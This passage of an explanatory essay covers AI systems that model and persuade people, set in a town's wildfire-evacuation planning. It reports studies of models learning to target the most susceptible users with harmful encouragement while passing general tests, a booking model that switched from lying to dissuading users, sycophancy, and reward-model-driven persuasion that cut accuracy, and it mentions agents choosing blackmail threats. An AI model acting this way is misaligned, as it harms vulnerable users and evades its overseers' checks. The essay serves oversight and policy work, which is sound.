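The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what it read about them and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. General tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change.

Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harm in therapy, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the general tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

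The study shows why random checks can miss this behaviour, but not how often it happens to real people, because the users were simulated and the models were small by today's standards. If a system mistreats 2% of residents, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs. The town should deliberately sample people who are frightened, isolated or dependent on the system, although finding them requires sensitive information. It could also use paid raters whom the system knows nothing about. Williams and colleagues point out that the system then can't target any one rater's weaknesses, but it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

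### Flattery and persuasion

Real users reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of online posts about personal conflicts where other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

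In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Afterwards, those who got the flattering one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. The study measured people's intentions, not what they later did, and the human judgements probably reflect American norms. But the results are direct evidence that a system can earn higher ratings with worse advice.

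Developers can check for flattery by describing the same quarrel to a model from each side. A model that tells both people they are right is probably flattering them. Developers can also ask users some weeks later how the advice turned out, or have outsiders rate it. Both take more effort than collecting thumbs-up ratings, and a more honest system may lose users to a flattering rival.

Persuasion experiments come even closer to optimising a model of people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. With open-source models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and a small model became about as persuasive as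 a much larger one. With leading commercial models of the time, the gain was about 0.6 points. Across the study, the methods that made the systems more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems with people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. These were text conversations, so the results may not apply to face-to-face canvassing.

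The advantage disappeared when the AI had to keep its messages as short as the debaters' and write them as slowly, apparently because it could no longer supply as much extra information. The town could impose a similar limit on messages about politics or its own performance. During a fire, the same limit could delay facts that residents need and make it harder to persuade them to leave. A better rule for emergencies might let the system choose messages by how well people understand them, forbid it to choose them by how much it predicts they will change people's opinions, and require every factual claim to be checked.

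### The risk to privacy

In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, personalising the replies increased their effect by less than half a point on average. But a small average can hide a large effect on a few people, like the susceptible 2% in the simulated therapy. Someone who wants to deceive Ana could also test hundreds of messages on her digital twin and send her only the most effective. In the blackmail tests, AI agents chose a threat based on a prediction about one person.

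A model of Ana can also expose things she never disclosed. A system could infer from her evening trips that a relative is in the clinic, and perhaps how ill he is. Her father never agreed to this. If the inference is wrong, she may have no way of finding out or correcting it, and an insurer or employer who obtained the model could act on it anyway. Deleting her interview doesn't protect her if the forecasts, trait scores or twin made from it remain. One warning sign is a request to use the model for something unrelated to evacuations, such as finding out who is likely to protest against the town's plans.

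The simplest protection is to collect less. Park and colleagues' twins did nearly as well with much shorter transcripts, so the town may not need a two-hour interview about each resident's life. It could ask residents whether they have a relative in the clinic and whether they would need a lift, then delete the answers after the fire season. Forecasts for whole streets are enough to decide how many buses to send. Predictions for named people are more useful for deciding whom to telephone, and without them the town will make some calls too late. Residents should be able to decide for themselves whether to accept that risk in exchange for privacy, and those who refuse to be modelled should still get the warning and a seat on the bus.
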